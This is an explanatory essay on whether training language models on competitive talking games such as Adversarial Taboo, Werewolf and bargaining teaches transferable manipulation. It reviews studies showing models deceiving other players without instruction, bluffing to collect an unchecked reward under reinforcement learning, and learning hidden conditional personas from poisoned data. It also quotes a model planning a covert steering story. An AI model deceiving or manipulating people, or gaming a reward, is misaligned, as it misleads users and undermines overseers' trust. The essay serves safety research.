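# Do competitive language games teach AI models transferable manipulation skills?

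## The games, and what would count as learning to manipulate

In Adversarial Taboo, a two-player conversation game, the attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without noticing. The defender tries to guess the word first. Researchers use this game and others that players win by talking to test and train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

Suppose the word is "candle". The attacker says the power has gone out in her building, an hour before friends arrive for dinner. The defender suggests a torch. She replies that the torch is dead, and its light would be too harsh for a dinner table anyway. The defender then suggests lighting a candle and loses, because he has said the word without being asked for it.

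The attacker chose each remark for its effect on what someone else would say next, and hid her purpose. That skill has obvious uses outside the game. If a company trains a language model on thousands of such games and rewards it whenever the opponent slips, does the model also become better at persuading or deceiving people who are not playing, or more likely to try? A high win rate establishes only the first of the four things that must be true for the answer to be yes: the model plays well, the training made it play well, the improvement carries over to other tasks, and what carries over is manipulation rather than, say, a larger vocabulary.

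### What the winner must get someone else to do

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Adversarial Taboo. In this version, a judge program gives the attacker a word, the attacker speaks first, and the players alternate for a fixed number of turns, ten in the paper's experiments. The judge also checks that each sentence is grammatical and relevant, so neither side can rely on nonsense. The attacker wins if the defender says the word or any form of it, such as "candles" for "candle". The defender can guess the word once, at any point, and wins if the guess is right. If it is wrong, play continues. A defender who hasn't guessed by the end must do so then, and a wrong guess at that point makes the game a tie. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain equals the other's loss.

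Yao and colleagues hoped the game would train abilities that models did not pick up from reading text: working out what a speaker is after when the speaker has reason to hide it, steering an open-ended conversation towards a goal, and using general knowledge to do both. They also hoped that competition would push players to develop new language skills. From the start, they expected these abilities to transfer beyond the game. They suggested that the attacker's skills could be useful in therapy, teaching and advertising, and the defender's in chatbots that resist malicious prompting.

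Later researchers changed one rule. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), which used the game to train models and found gains in reasoning, a defender who guesses wrongly loses immediately. The attacker can therefore also win by misleading the defender into guessing the wrong word.

Werewolf, a version of the 1986 party game Mafia, is a hidden-role game in which a few werewolves secretly work against a majority of villagers. The werewolves know one another, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night the werewolves kill a villager, and each day the survivors argue about who the werewolves are and vote one player out. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves usually win once they equal the villagers in number. A werewolf must therefore get villagers to vote against another villager, while a villager can use honest argument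 to get the others to vote against a real werewolf.

In Avalon, a similar game, five to ten players vote on which of them to send on a series of quests. A hidden minority can sabotage any quest they join, so they need the others to approve a team that includes at least one of them. One loyal player, Merlin, knows who most of the saboteurs are. He has to guide his own side but, like the saboteurs, must hide his role, because they can still win at the end by identifying him.

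In two-party bargaining, the players haggle over a price or divide a set of goods. Each has a limit, or a set of preferences, that the other cannot see. A player does well by getting the other to concede, usually by changing what the other believes about that limit. Bargaining is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly coincide. Both lose if they walk away from a deal that would have suited them, and both can gain from a trade if they value the goods differently. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) used a simpler form. Two models talk for three rounds, then each states how much it values a pot of 100 tokens, and the pot is split in proportion to the two statements. If both truly value it at 10 and one says 30 while the other answers honestly, the liar gets 75 tokens instead of 50.

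Allan Calhamer devised the board game Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and the first to hold a majority of the supply centres on the map wins. There are no dice, and every army and fleet has the same strength, so an attack on an occupied province succeeds only with support from other units, often a neighbour's. Players negotiate before each set of moves, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. They are free to break their promises. To win, a player must get rivals to lend their units or leave a border unguarded. An alliance can benefit its members for years of game time, until one of them would gain more by breaking it.

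### How a model learns from winning

A language model writes one fragment of a word at a time. The probability of each fragment depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights. The simplest kind of training adjusts them to make example texts more probable.

Reinforcement fine-tuning starts with a model that can already write and replaces the examples with a score. The model plays a whole game, and a program returns a number, say 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make replies from high-scoring games more probable and replies from low-scoring games less probable, and the cycle repeats. In this basic form, the score applies to the whole game. If the remark about the dead torch won the game, it becomes more probable, but so does everything else the attacker said in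 that game. It takes many games for the remarks that help to be reinforced more than those that merely happened to be there.

In self-play, the model plays against copies of itself and learns from the results, so improvements in attack make defence harder, and vice versa. Yao and colleagues tested a similar process by hand, using simple question-asking and question-answering programs and strategies they wrote themselves. An attacker that asked directly about the target word won 99.5% of games against a defender with no defence, but only 39.7% against one that tried to guess the word from such questions. An attacker that hid the target behind related topics won 70.8%, and a more guarded defender then cut that to 55.7%. Self-play makes winning strategies more common without a researcher writing them, and in this experiment concealing the target restored the attacker's lead.

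### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what another party believes or does through communication, honest or not. Deception means causing, or trying to cause, another party to hold a false belief, whether by a false statement, a misleading truth or silence. Manipulation means influencing a target by bypassing their judgement, with or without a false statement. The three overlap a good deal, but they can also occur separately in the games.

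In a game of Werewolf, a villager reminds the other players that Ben twice defended someone who turned out to be a werewolf, and the vote swings against Ben. She has persuaded them with a reason they could check. In a game of Adversarial Taboo with the target word "ring", the attacker complains, truthfully, that his phone battery keeps dying. The defender decides that the word must be "battery", avoids saying it, and offers to give him a ring on the landline. His complaint was true, and it worked by drawing her attention to the wrong word. In another game of Werewolf, a werewolf falsely claims to be the seer, the villager who can learn other players' roles, after the real seer has already proved herself. Nobody believes him, and the players laugh and vote him out.

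Philosophers make some of these distinctions differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception requires that someone end up with a false belief. For research on models, it makes sense to count failed attempts to deceive too, because a transcript records what the model wrote but often not what the listener came to think. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a special case of manipulation, so its figures for manipulation include lies.

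Manipulation is the hardest of the three to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure, and finds serious problems with each. In one version, from the philosopher Alan Strudler, the influence has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain" of events leading to it. This closely fits Adversarial Taboo, where the candle conversation stops working once the defender sees where it is heading. But nagging is open, and a bargaining model could well learn to nag, so "getting round" someone's judgement has to include wearing it down.

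A win does not prove that any of this took place. Yao and colleagues also set an automated attacker against human defenders. Defenders who did not know they were in a game said the target word in 60% of fifty games, and those who knew the rules said it in 46% of another fifty. The attacker only picked old Reddit posts whose original replies had contained the word, without modelling the defender's judgement or how to get round it.

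Some philosophers would say that such a program cannot manipulate, because manipulation requires intent. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think influence is manipulative if it operates without regard to whether it gives the target good reasons. Zaman and colleagues avoid the dispute by judging what a model's output does and making no claim about its intentions. This is the practical choice for measurement, but the standard is loose enough that the Reddit program arguably meets it.

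### Capability, propensity and transfer

A capability is how well a model can do something when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly defines a system as having a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". A propensity is how often a model does something when it has the choice. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* as what a system tends to do. Training on games could change one without changing the other. After ten thousand rounds of Werewolf, a model might be better at lying but never lie to a customer, or it might be no better at lying but do it more often.

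Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference in a formula. For capability they take a standard model from the theory of testing, in which the chance of success at a task is

σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, θ has to fall inside a band between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, and the chance of success is proportional to

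σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

which is a hill and not a slope. Readiness to mislead has this shape. A werewolf with too little of it loses, and a shop assistant with the same amount as a good werewolf gives customers false answers. If training on the game raises θ, and θ stays high when the model goes to work in the shop, the propensity has transferred.

That assumes θ is reasonably stable. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, but these were propensities like risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. The evidence on manipulation is less encouraging. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated in each of five settings, and the model that ranked first in debates ranked last in sales. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means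 no relation.

Six models is a small sample, and the scores measure different things. The debate score measured how far jurors' beliefs moved, which is closer to capability, while the sales score counted false and misleading answers, which is closer to propensity. That difference may explain part of the mismatch, since Akbulut and colleagues found in experiments with 10,101 people that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed anyone's mind or behaviour. Zaman and colleagues also did not train their models on games, so their results don't show whether such training would shift a model in all five settings at once.

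Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the training task, such as Adversarial Taboo with new words or a different turn limit. Far transfer is improvement on tasks with different rules, settings and audiences, such as talking a stranger into a purchase. A held-out game, one the model did not train on, can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much it shares with the training game. The best-known taxonomy of transfer in people is by the psychologists Barnett and Ceci. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarises research showing that near transfer succeeds fairly often, while far transfer often fails because surface differences hide the structure that two tasks share.

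Models also improve less on tasks that are further from their training, but the drop is less sharp. In *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), reinforcement learning produced a normalised gain of 39.0% on the nearest tasks and 12.3% and 16.8% on the two most distant sets. Training a model to copy reference solutions produced a gain of 3.0% on the nearest tasks and roughly no gain, or a loss, on the distant ones. However, similarity does not reliably predict transfer. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (2026), learning one role in a Taboo game did not help a model play the other, even though training on each role changed the weights in similar ways.

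### Lies that the rules allow

Many players would find the worry misplaced, because a bluff wrongs nobody when everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing. This view has good philosophical support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hugo Grotius held that one cannot strictly lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths. Thomas Carson makes a similar point about two hardened negotiators who each know that the other is misstating his limit. Neither vouches for the truth of "that is the highest I can go", so on Carson's definition neither lies. *The Moral Poker Face* notes that this defence does not carry over to everyday situations, where people, unlike poker players, do not know to expect bluffing.

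The objection holds within the game. The players have agreed to be deceived, so a werewolf who lies about being a werewolf is not dishonest in any sense that should trouble us. But that agreement does not affect the score, and training makes winning replies more probable. Afterwards, the model may produce such replies only when the text shows that a game is under way, or it may produce them wherever they would work. Models of both kinds could have the same record at Werewolf, so telling them apart requires tests outside the game.

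## What a reward for winning can teach, in theory

In two separate games of Werewolf, a villager persuades the other players to vote out Ben, who really is a werewolf. In the first game, the villager accurately recalls that Ben changed his story overnight. In the second, the villager invents a conversation in which Ben gave himself away. Both villagers win and receive the same score of 1, so training makes both the true speech and the invented one more probable.

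A reward for winning can still discourage lying indirectly. If the other players check claims and vote against anyone they catch lying, a model that invents conversations loses games and learns to do it less. But training then discourages only the lies that these particular players catch, so what the model learns depends on its opponents as well as on the rules.

### Reasoning, tricks and influence

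A model that wins more often after training may have become better at reasoning in general. To win at Adversarial Taboo, it has to keep track of what has been said, rule out candidate words and plan several turns ahead, which are also useful skills for logic problems. Better reasoning should carry over to tasks with no opponent, such as mathematics. It may also make the model somewhat more persuasive, because people who reason well tend to argue well, but it gives the model no particular reason to mislead anyone.

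The model may instead have learned tricks that work on its training opponent. The direct questions in Yao and colleagues' experiments, for example, worked far less well once the defender used them to guess the word. Such a trick should still work on new target words but fail against a different opponent. So if the model trained against only one opponent, a high win rate on new words is weak evidence that it learned anything broader.

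The third possibility is that the model learns a general skill at influence: working out what a listener believes and wants, choosing a remark that will sway them, and hiding the remark's purpose when that helps. This skill should work on opponents the model has never met, including people, and in settings that don't look like games. It should do little to raise the model's mathematics scores or to sway a listener who can check every claim. It is not manipulation in itself, since a seller who can tell what a customer cares about can use that to make a better honest offer.

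These can all grow in the same training run, and the win rate reflects their combined effect. Game theory helps predict which of them a given game will reward, because it shows when a perfect opponent would respond to talk.

### When talk can change the outcome

Suppose Ana knows which of two boxes holds a prize. Ben picks a box and keeps the prize if he finds it; otherwise Ana keeps it. Before he picks, Ana says, "It's in the left one." Economists call her remark cheap talk because it affects the result only through what Ben does next. The game is zero-sum, so her remark gives Ben no reason to choose the left box or avoid it.

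Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, states the general result that when a speaker and a listener have exactly opposed interests, every equilibrium gives both of them the same payoffs as one in which the speaker babbles, meaning that her words carry no information. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Ben, the listener, can ignore Ana, so he must do at least as well as he would if she babbled. Ana, the speaker, can say the same thing wherever the prize is, so she must also do at least as well as she would by babbling. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that.

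If a model gains from cheap talk in such a game, its opponent is making mistakes. The opponent may believe too much, or may disbelieve so predictably that the model can steer it by telling the truth. Training rewards the model for finding these mistakes. The model could use what it learns on people if they make the same mistakes, but not if only its training opponent does. In self-play the opponent also learns, so the mistakes may disappear and progress may stall.

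This result doesn't cover Adversarial Taboo, where the words are the moves. The defender can't simply ignore the attacker, because he has to give relevant replies, and a reply can lose him the game. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, considers zero-sum games closer to Taboo, in which one player has private information and the other sees what she does. He finds that when the players randomise in equilibrium, the informed player's behaviour is typically deceptive. He defines a message as deceptive if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. This definition is broad, and an attacker who avoids an obvious clue would often meet it. Even so, Sobel's finding suggests that perfect play in a game like Taboo may well include deception, so training against better opponents would not necessarily remove it.

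Hidden-role games are an exception to the result for a different reason. Werewolf is zero-sum between the two teams, but the villagers have to find one another, and talk can help them do it. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, give a small example. Two loyal players and a traitor elect one of the three, and the loyal side wins if that player is loyal. If the two loyal cards are identical, the traitor can pretend to hold one, and the loyal side can win at most two-thirds of the time. If each loyal card has a different mark, everyone can announce a mark. The traitor can at best copy one of the two, so whoever makes a unique claim must be loyal, and the loyal side wins every time using only public talk.

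This is also why a werewolf's lies can work. Villagers who ignored every claim would be safe from false ones, but they would lose the true ones that help them win. Carminati and colleagues also point out that the best strategy may look nothing like ordinary argument. If the werewolves had to fix their strategy first, the villagers could agree on a passphrase that the werewolves did not know. Villagers trained against one unchanging werewolf model might discover such a code, which would win them many games without making them more persuasive to anyone else.

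In mixed-motive games, even two players can gain from talking. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two players' preferences are, the more the sender can usefully reveal.

One of Wolitzky's examples shows why the sender can't simply tell the truth. The sender sees a number, which is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the sender wants an action 3/16 higher. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would miss his target by 3/16 if he reported 0, but by only 1/16 if he reported 1/4. He would therefore lie, so the receiver can't believe every report. But if 1/4 and 3/4 are much more common than the other two numbers, the receiver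 can still believe "it's in the lower half" and "it's in the upper half", because a sender who saw 1/4 would end up further from his target if he claimed the upper half.

Honest talk can also help a seller. In another example that Wolitzky discusses, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. If the seller truthfully says which is better for the buyer, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides are better off. A reward for sales would reinforce this honest advice too.

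In a mixed-motive game, unlike in the game with the boxes, a listener does worse if he ignores what he hears. He has good reason to believe some claims, and a liar can take advantage of that. However, lies don't always deceive. Sobel notes that sellers who inflate their claims are lying but fool nobody if everyone expects the inflation and discounts the claims accordingly.

Current models do mislead other players in mixed-motive games without being told to. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four models in a game with three rooms of food and one "death room", and told only one of them which room was which. A player alone in a food room earned 2 points, two sharing earned 1 each, and a larger group earned nothing, so the informed player had a reason to keep the others away from the food. Across eight models in that role, 73% of runs were deceptive, under a definition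 that includes keeping silent. When the researchers told all the players that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. This fits the idea that a model misleads less when its listeners have reason to be suspicious, although the announcement may also have prompted the models to think about sharing what they knew.

### A bluff and the buyers who believe it

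Suppose a model is learning to sell, and an honest offer earns it a reward of 4. It can also bluff that another buyer is waiting, which earns 7 if the buyer believes it and 0 if the buyer walks away. If buyers believe a share q of bluffs, a bluff earns 7q on average, so bluffing earns more than an honest offer when q is above 4/7, or about 57%.

The buyers in training believe 80% of bluffs, so a bluff earns 5.6 on average, and training pushes the model towards bluffing on every deal. The company then puts the model to work with outsiders, who believe only 40% of bluffs, so a bluff earns 2.8 on average. If the model keeps bluffing, it earns 30% less than it would by being honest.

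The readiness to bluff has transferred completely, and 40 of every 100 outsiders now believe something false. Someone who looked only at the earnings would conclude that the training had failed to transfer.

Suppose half of the outsiders believe 80% of bluffs and the other half believe none, which again makes 40% overall. A model with a skill general enough to tell the two groups apart would bluff only the first and make honest offers to the second, earning 4.8 on average. It would tell half as many lies as the model that always bluffs but deceive the same number of people. Whether the skill appears to have transferred can therefore depend on whether we measure earnings, lies told or people deceived.

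In self-play, the buyers learn too. As they become more sceptical, q falls towards 4/7, where the model earns the same from a bluff as from an honest offer. If the buyers never learn, the advantage of bluffing doesn't shrink in this way.

### When training favours the bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use this kind of comparison to make a prediction about reinforcement learning. Their models did not play games but judged computer programs, solved logic puzzles in a rule language called Datalog, and answered grade-school maths problems. A program assigned the reward in these tasks, and nobody heard the bluff and decided whether to believe it.

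In the programming task, the model has to say whether a piece of code is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the code fails, and a checker tests that input. If it answers "correct", the model gets a reward without a check, so on buggy code this answer is a bluff that always gets a reward of b. The honest answer, "buggy", gets a reward of r only if the model finds a working counterexample, which it does with probability p. The bluff is therefore the safe choice, unlike in the sales example, where the honest offer was safe.

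The researchers trained with GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains both bluffs and honest attempts, the bluffs score above average when b is larger than pr, and the attempts do when pr is larger than b. This gives a simple prediction: honesty survives if

pr/b > 1.

Before training, one of the coding models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff.

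The fuller condition has a correction for programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and learning to give it there makes the model more likely to give it everywhere. A training step therefore makes the model more honest about buggy programs only if

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ is the strength of this pull and p̃ is the success rate, with more weight on the programs about which the model still gives both answers. The pull weakens once the model has settled on its answers for the correct programs. A run just above the simple threshold should therefore drift towards bluffing at first and then recover, and the Datalog runs did so.

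The researchers counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. For six of the combinations, the researchers could place the threshold for collapse between a ratio at which runs collapsed and one at which they did not. That range contained 1 in four combinations and lay slightly below 1 in the other two.

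Runs can survive slightly below the threshold because p changes during training as the model gets better at producing valid answers. If it improves fast enough, honest attempts become worthwhile before the model stops making them. This is the race in the title. To test it, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five runs with a real checker survived. In the Datalog models that collapsed, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still separate the true cases from the false ones. The models still represented the distinction but had stopped reporting it, so their answers can fairly be called bluffs.

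The evidence is narrow. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, small by current standards, training lasted at most 200 steps, and most of the measured limits come from a single run. The theory also needs a change before it applies to a bargaining game, because practice there may improve the bluff, whereas in the checked tasks it improves the honest answer. A seller whose bluffs convince 50% of buyers at first is below the 4/7 threshold, but it could still end up dishonest if it learns to bluff more convincingly before it stops trying. Buyers could also become more sceptical over the same period, and the experiments had no equivalent of this.

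They do contain a small case of spillover, in which the reward for finding bugs changed the two coding models' answers on programs without any. When the reward for the honest answer was too high, at pr/b = 3, the models began to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

### A role or a character

It is harder to say how far such a change would spread beyond the game. There are two main accounts. One is that the model learns something like "in this role, deceive". The other is that its general character shifts, making it somewhat more deceptive everywhere.

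Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for the first account in *Conditional misalignment*. They argue that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when a prompt resembles the training material. One model was trained on recipes that were mostly harmless but included poison in the fish dishes. It gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when asked about fishing or the sea.

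If Werewolf training works this way, a model later used to answer a phone company's customers should be as honest about refunds as it was before the training. It should lie again when a prompt mentions secret roles, rivals or a score, and do so more often the more the prompt resembles the game. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that most strongly brought back a suppressed behaviour were those that put the model in an internal state closest to its state during training. A person reading a prompt may therefore not notice the resemblance that matters.

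Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a version of the second account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a language model can write many characters, and that training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Each training example makes the assistant more like a character who would give that reply in that situation. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people. On this account, a model that learned to lie in games should become less honest about refunds. It should also mislead in ways that no game rewarded, such as saying it had finished a task when it hadn't, even when it gained nothing by lying.

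But the situation matters on this account too. Marks and colleagues compare praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. A model playing a werewolf, under rules that require it to lie, looks much more like the second child. If they are right, clearly labelled games should have little effect on the assistant's character, and training is more dangerous when the model lies without any sign that lying is part of the game.

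The label may not protect completely, though. Dubiński and colleagues studied training prompts that presented bad behaviour as acceptable. The models behaved well without those prompts, but similar wording could bring the bad behaviour back, even when the new wording meant the opposite. By analogy, a model trained under "this is a game, and you may lie" might lie when told "this is not a game, and you must not lie".

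Both accounts suggest that bargaining deserves the most attention. A Werewolf prompt is easy to recognize as a game because it mentions werewolves, villagers and nightly killings. But a bargaining prompt can consist of a product, a price limit and an instruction to get the best deal, and a company might write the same prompt for a model that sells to real customers.

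## Training on forbidden-word games

In 2024, researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, on Adversarial Taboo to see whether the game would improve their reasoning. They described the method, SPAG (self-play of adversarial language games), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. Both models date from 2023 and are small and weak by current standards, so their scores are outdated. The experiment is still useful because the researchers compared the game with several other kinds of training.

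### How SPAG worked

Neither model could reliably follow the rules at first, so the researchers began by training both to imitate GPT-4. GPT-4 played one game against itself for each of 30,000 common words, and the models were trained to reproduce the winner's remarks, whether the winner was the attacker or the defender. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model helped preserve its other abilities.

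Next, each model played against a copy of itself, with target words drawn from a list of the 50,000 most common words so that the conversations would cover many topics. A game lasted at most five turns. A program, rather than a person or another model, judged the results by searching the conversation for forms of the target word, such as plurals and past tenses. This took little computation but missed some related words. In one game with the target word "vaccine", the defender answered a question with "vaccination". The program didn't count this as a use of the target word, and the defender went on to guess the word and win.

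The researchers wrote the goal of self-play as

max_μ min_ν E[R],

where μ is the attacker's strategy, ν is the defender's, and E[R] is the attacker's average score. For any attacker, imagine the defender who would hold that average down the most. The best attacker is the one who still scores highest against such a defender.

The actual training only approximated this. One model played both roles, and the prompt specified which. In each of three rounds, the researchers collected games from a frozen copy of the model and trained the model on them. Each later round started with the improved model from the round before. Later remarks counted for more in training. In a five-turn game, the last had about 2.4 times the weight of the first. The researchers also mixed in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions with replies, to preserve the models' general language skills.

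The researchers found that penalising unsuccessful remarks made training unstable, so they kept only the winner's side of each game. This weakens one of the pressures towards honesty described earlier. If a defender saw through an attacker's false story and won, the training did not penalise the story. The story became less likely only to the extent that other remarks became more likely.

### What the contest added

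The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge and took a geometric mean of the scores.

| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, best of three rounds | 50.82 | 53.68 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then ordinary fine-tuning | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
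| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA-2 gained 3.41 points in all from a starting score of 49.17, but 1.05 of them came from imitating GPT-4, before any self-play. A control given ordinary fine-tuning after imitation, instead of self-play, gained another 0.98 and reached 51.20. This control is the fair comparison because the self-play rounds also included the Alpaca data. Self-play led it by 0.49 points after one round and by 1.38 after three. For Baichuan-2, the leads were 0.29 and 0.95.

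The researchers compared this control only with the first round of self-play, so longer training could explain some of the lead in later rounds. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because when they fine-tuned the original models on Alpaca alone for three rounds, LLaMA-2 peaked after the second and Baichuan-2 got worse with each round.

It is harder to tell whether the models benefited from competing or just from playing. The researchers also trained LLaMA-2 on two games without an adversary. In 20 Questions, one player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions, and Guess-My-City is a similar game about cities. After imitation and a round of self-play, the models averaged 47.79 and 48.78, both below the untrained model's average. The researchers concluded that the adversarial setup matters.

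This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Imitating games of 20 Questions had already lowered LLaMA-2's average to 46.43. The round of self-play then raised it by 1.36 points, almost as much as the 1.47 from the first round of Taboo, but some of that gain may have been recovery from the drop caused by imitation. Self-play on Guess-My-City did lower the average, by 0.68, but the researchers suspected that its topics were too narrow. Both games also had only 10,000 self-played conversations. A better control would keep Taboo's words and turn limit but let both players win when the second one guesses the word. Without it, we can attribute a gain of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points on LLaMA-2 to self-play on Taboo, but we can't say how much of that came from the contest.

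The models got better at the game. On a test list of 168 everyday words, their win rate against GPT-4 rose with every round of training. When the trained models played one another, later versions were harder to beat as defenders. Their conversations also became shorter, as expected when the reward favours a quick win.

The games the researchers published read more like quizzes than confidence tricks. One attacker, whose word was "credit", asked what a good record of paying back debts gives you access to, and the defender answered "credit cards and loans". In the eight published games between trained models, the nearest thing to a lie is an attacker's claim to have been reading an article about public health, and that attacker lost. Eight games are too few to show how often the models invented such claims.

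### When self-play stalls

Many newer methods compare each result with a baseline, a running average of the model's scores in that role. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the model's replies. If every game ends the same way, the baseline comes to equal the result, the advantage falls to zero, and the model stops learning.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, saw this happen to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, during self-play on a negotiation game. Its training reward rose and its games grew longer, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell. To track the problem, they measured how varied the results were with

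H = −(1/log 3) Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the shares p of wins, draws and losses. H is 1 when the three are equally common and 0 when every game ends in the same way. In their runs it soon fell close to zero.

These models stalled in self-play because they had settled into a routine with their own copies, while still failing to win most games against outside opponents. This is less reassuring than the kind of stall described earlier, in which players learn to resist each other's tricks.

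The remedy, which the researchers named DEPT, keeps two running averages of the reward in each role. The fast one gives the latest result half the weight, and the slow one gives it a twentieth. When the two averages are close together, the rewards have stopped changing. DEPT combines this with H to decide how strongly to intervene:

λ = (1 − tanh |b_fast − b_slow|) · √(1 − H).

Here b_fast and b_slow are the two averages, and tanh turns the gap between them into a number from 0 to 1. So λ is near 1 only when the rewards are steady and the results are predictable. When λ is low, DEPT uses the slow average as the baseline. As λ rises, DEPT replaces it with a baseline that depends on whether a result is common or rare.

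If every game in a batch is a draw, worth 0, the ordinary baseline is also 0 and the model learns nothing. With λ at 1, DEPT instead uses the highest value that the fast average has ever reached as the baseline, say 0.3. Each draw then counts as −0.3, and training makes the replies in those games less probable. For unusual results, DEPT uses the lowest value that the fast average has reached as the baseline, say −0.5. If the next batch contains a single win, it counts as about 1.5 instead of 1, while a single loss counts as about −0.5 instead of −1. Training therefore rewards a departure from the model's routine more when it works and penalizes it less when it fails. In a forbidden-word game, this favors traps that the opponent hasn't yet learned to expect.

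### Don't Say It

One of the study's three games was Don't Say It, a variant of Taboo in which each player has a secret word and tries to get the other to say it. Both players attack and defend at once, and neither can win by guessing. If neither player says the other's word within 20 turns, the game is a draw.

Wang and colleagues tested their models against GPT-5.1 and two lightweight Gemini models, none of which had been a training opponent. The untrained Qwen3-4B won 3.39% of its games on average. Its average win rate was 56.73% after training with DEPT, compared with 26.17% after training with SPAG's method and 45.88% after training with SPIRAL, another self-play method.

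Part of this rise came from the model learning to play at all. The researchers started from a base model, which is trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and they penalised badly formatted replies more heavily than losses. The model did about equally well against all three outside opponents, so it had learned more than how to beat a copy of itself. But those opponents were all language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have.

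The researchers also tested a harder variant, with rarer and more abstract words and only ten turns. The untrained model won 0.39% of these games and the DEPT model won 22.92%. The models didn't necessarily lose the rest, since draws also count as games not won and a shorter game probably produces more of them. DEPT led the next-best method by more than ten percentage points in the standard game, for both Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B, but by less than one in the harder variant. Some skill carried over to the new words and shorter games, but most of DEPT's advantage over other training methods did not.

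DEPT raised Qwen3-4B's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge from 31.07 to 38.68. The second figure is an average over three models, one trained on Don't Say It and two on bargaining games, so we can't tell how much the word game contributed. Wang and colleagues suggest that DEPT improves reasoning more because it produces stronger players. Their other results for Qwen3-4B don't fit this explanation well. GRPO's models played better than SPAG's in all three games, but they averaged 30.38 on the benchmarks, below the untrained model, while SPAG's averaged 35.06.

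### What the researchers did not test

Both studies tested game play and reasoning, but neither tested whether training made a model more persuasive or deceptive outside the game, or counted how often the model made false statements before and after training. The SPAG researchers wrote that it was unclear whether their models had learned "cheating, bluffing, or other disgraceful tricks" to win, and they urged developers to check self-played models as exhaustively as possible.

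Two years later, Wang and colleagues described Don't Say It as a test of "linguistic manipulation" and considered the skills it requires relevant to persuasion and to defence against social engineering (tricking people into giving something away). But their tests outside the game covered only mathematics and general knowledge, and the limitations they listed were heavy computing requirements and slow responses.

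They published an example of a trained model's reasoning. Its secret word was "comb". It planned to start with a broad topic and narrow it gradually so that the opponent would not notice the prompting. It then wrote that it was thinking about treating its hair better and asked for tips. This is an invented story with a hidden purpose, and it looks much more like manipulation than the quiz questions in the SPAG games. However, the prompt had told the model to be subtle, and an untrained model might have done the same, so the example can't show what training changed.

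### The same game as a safety test

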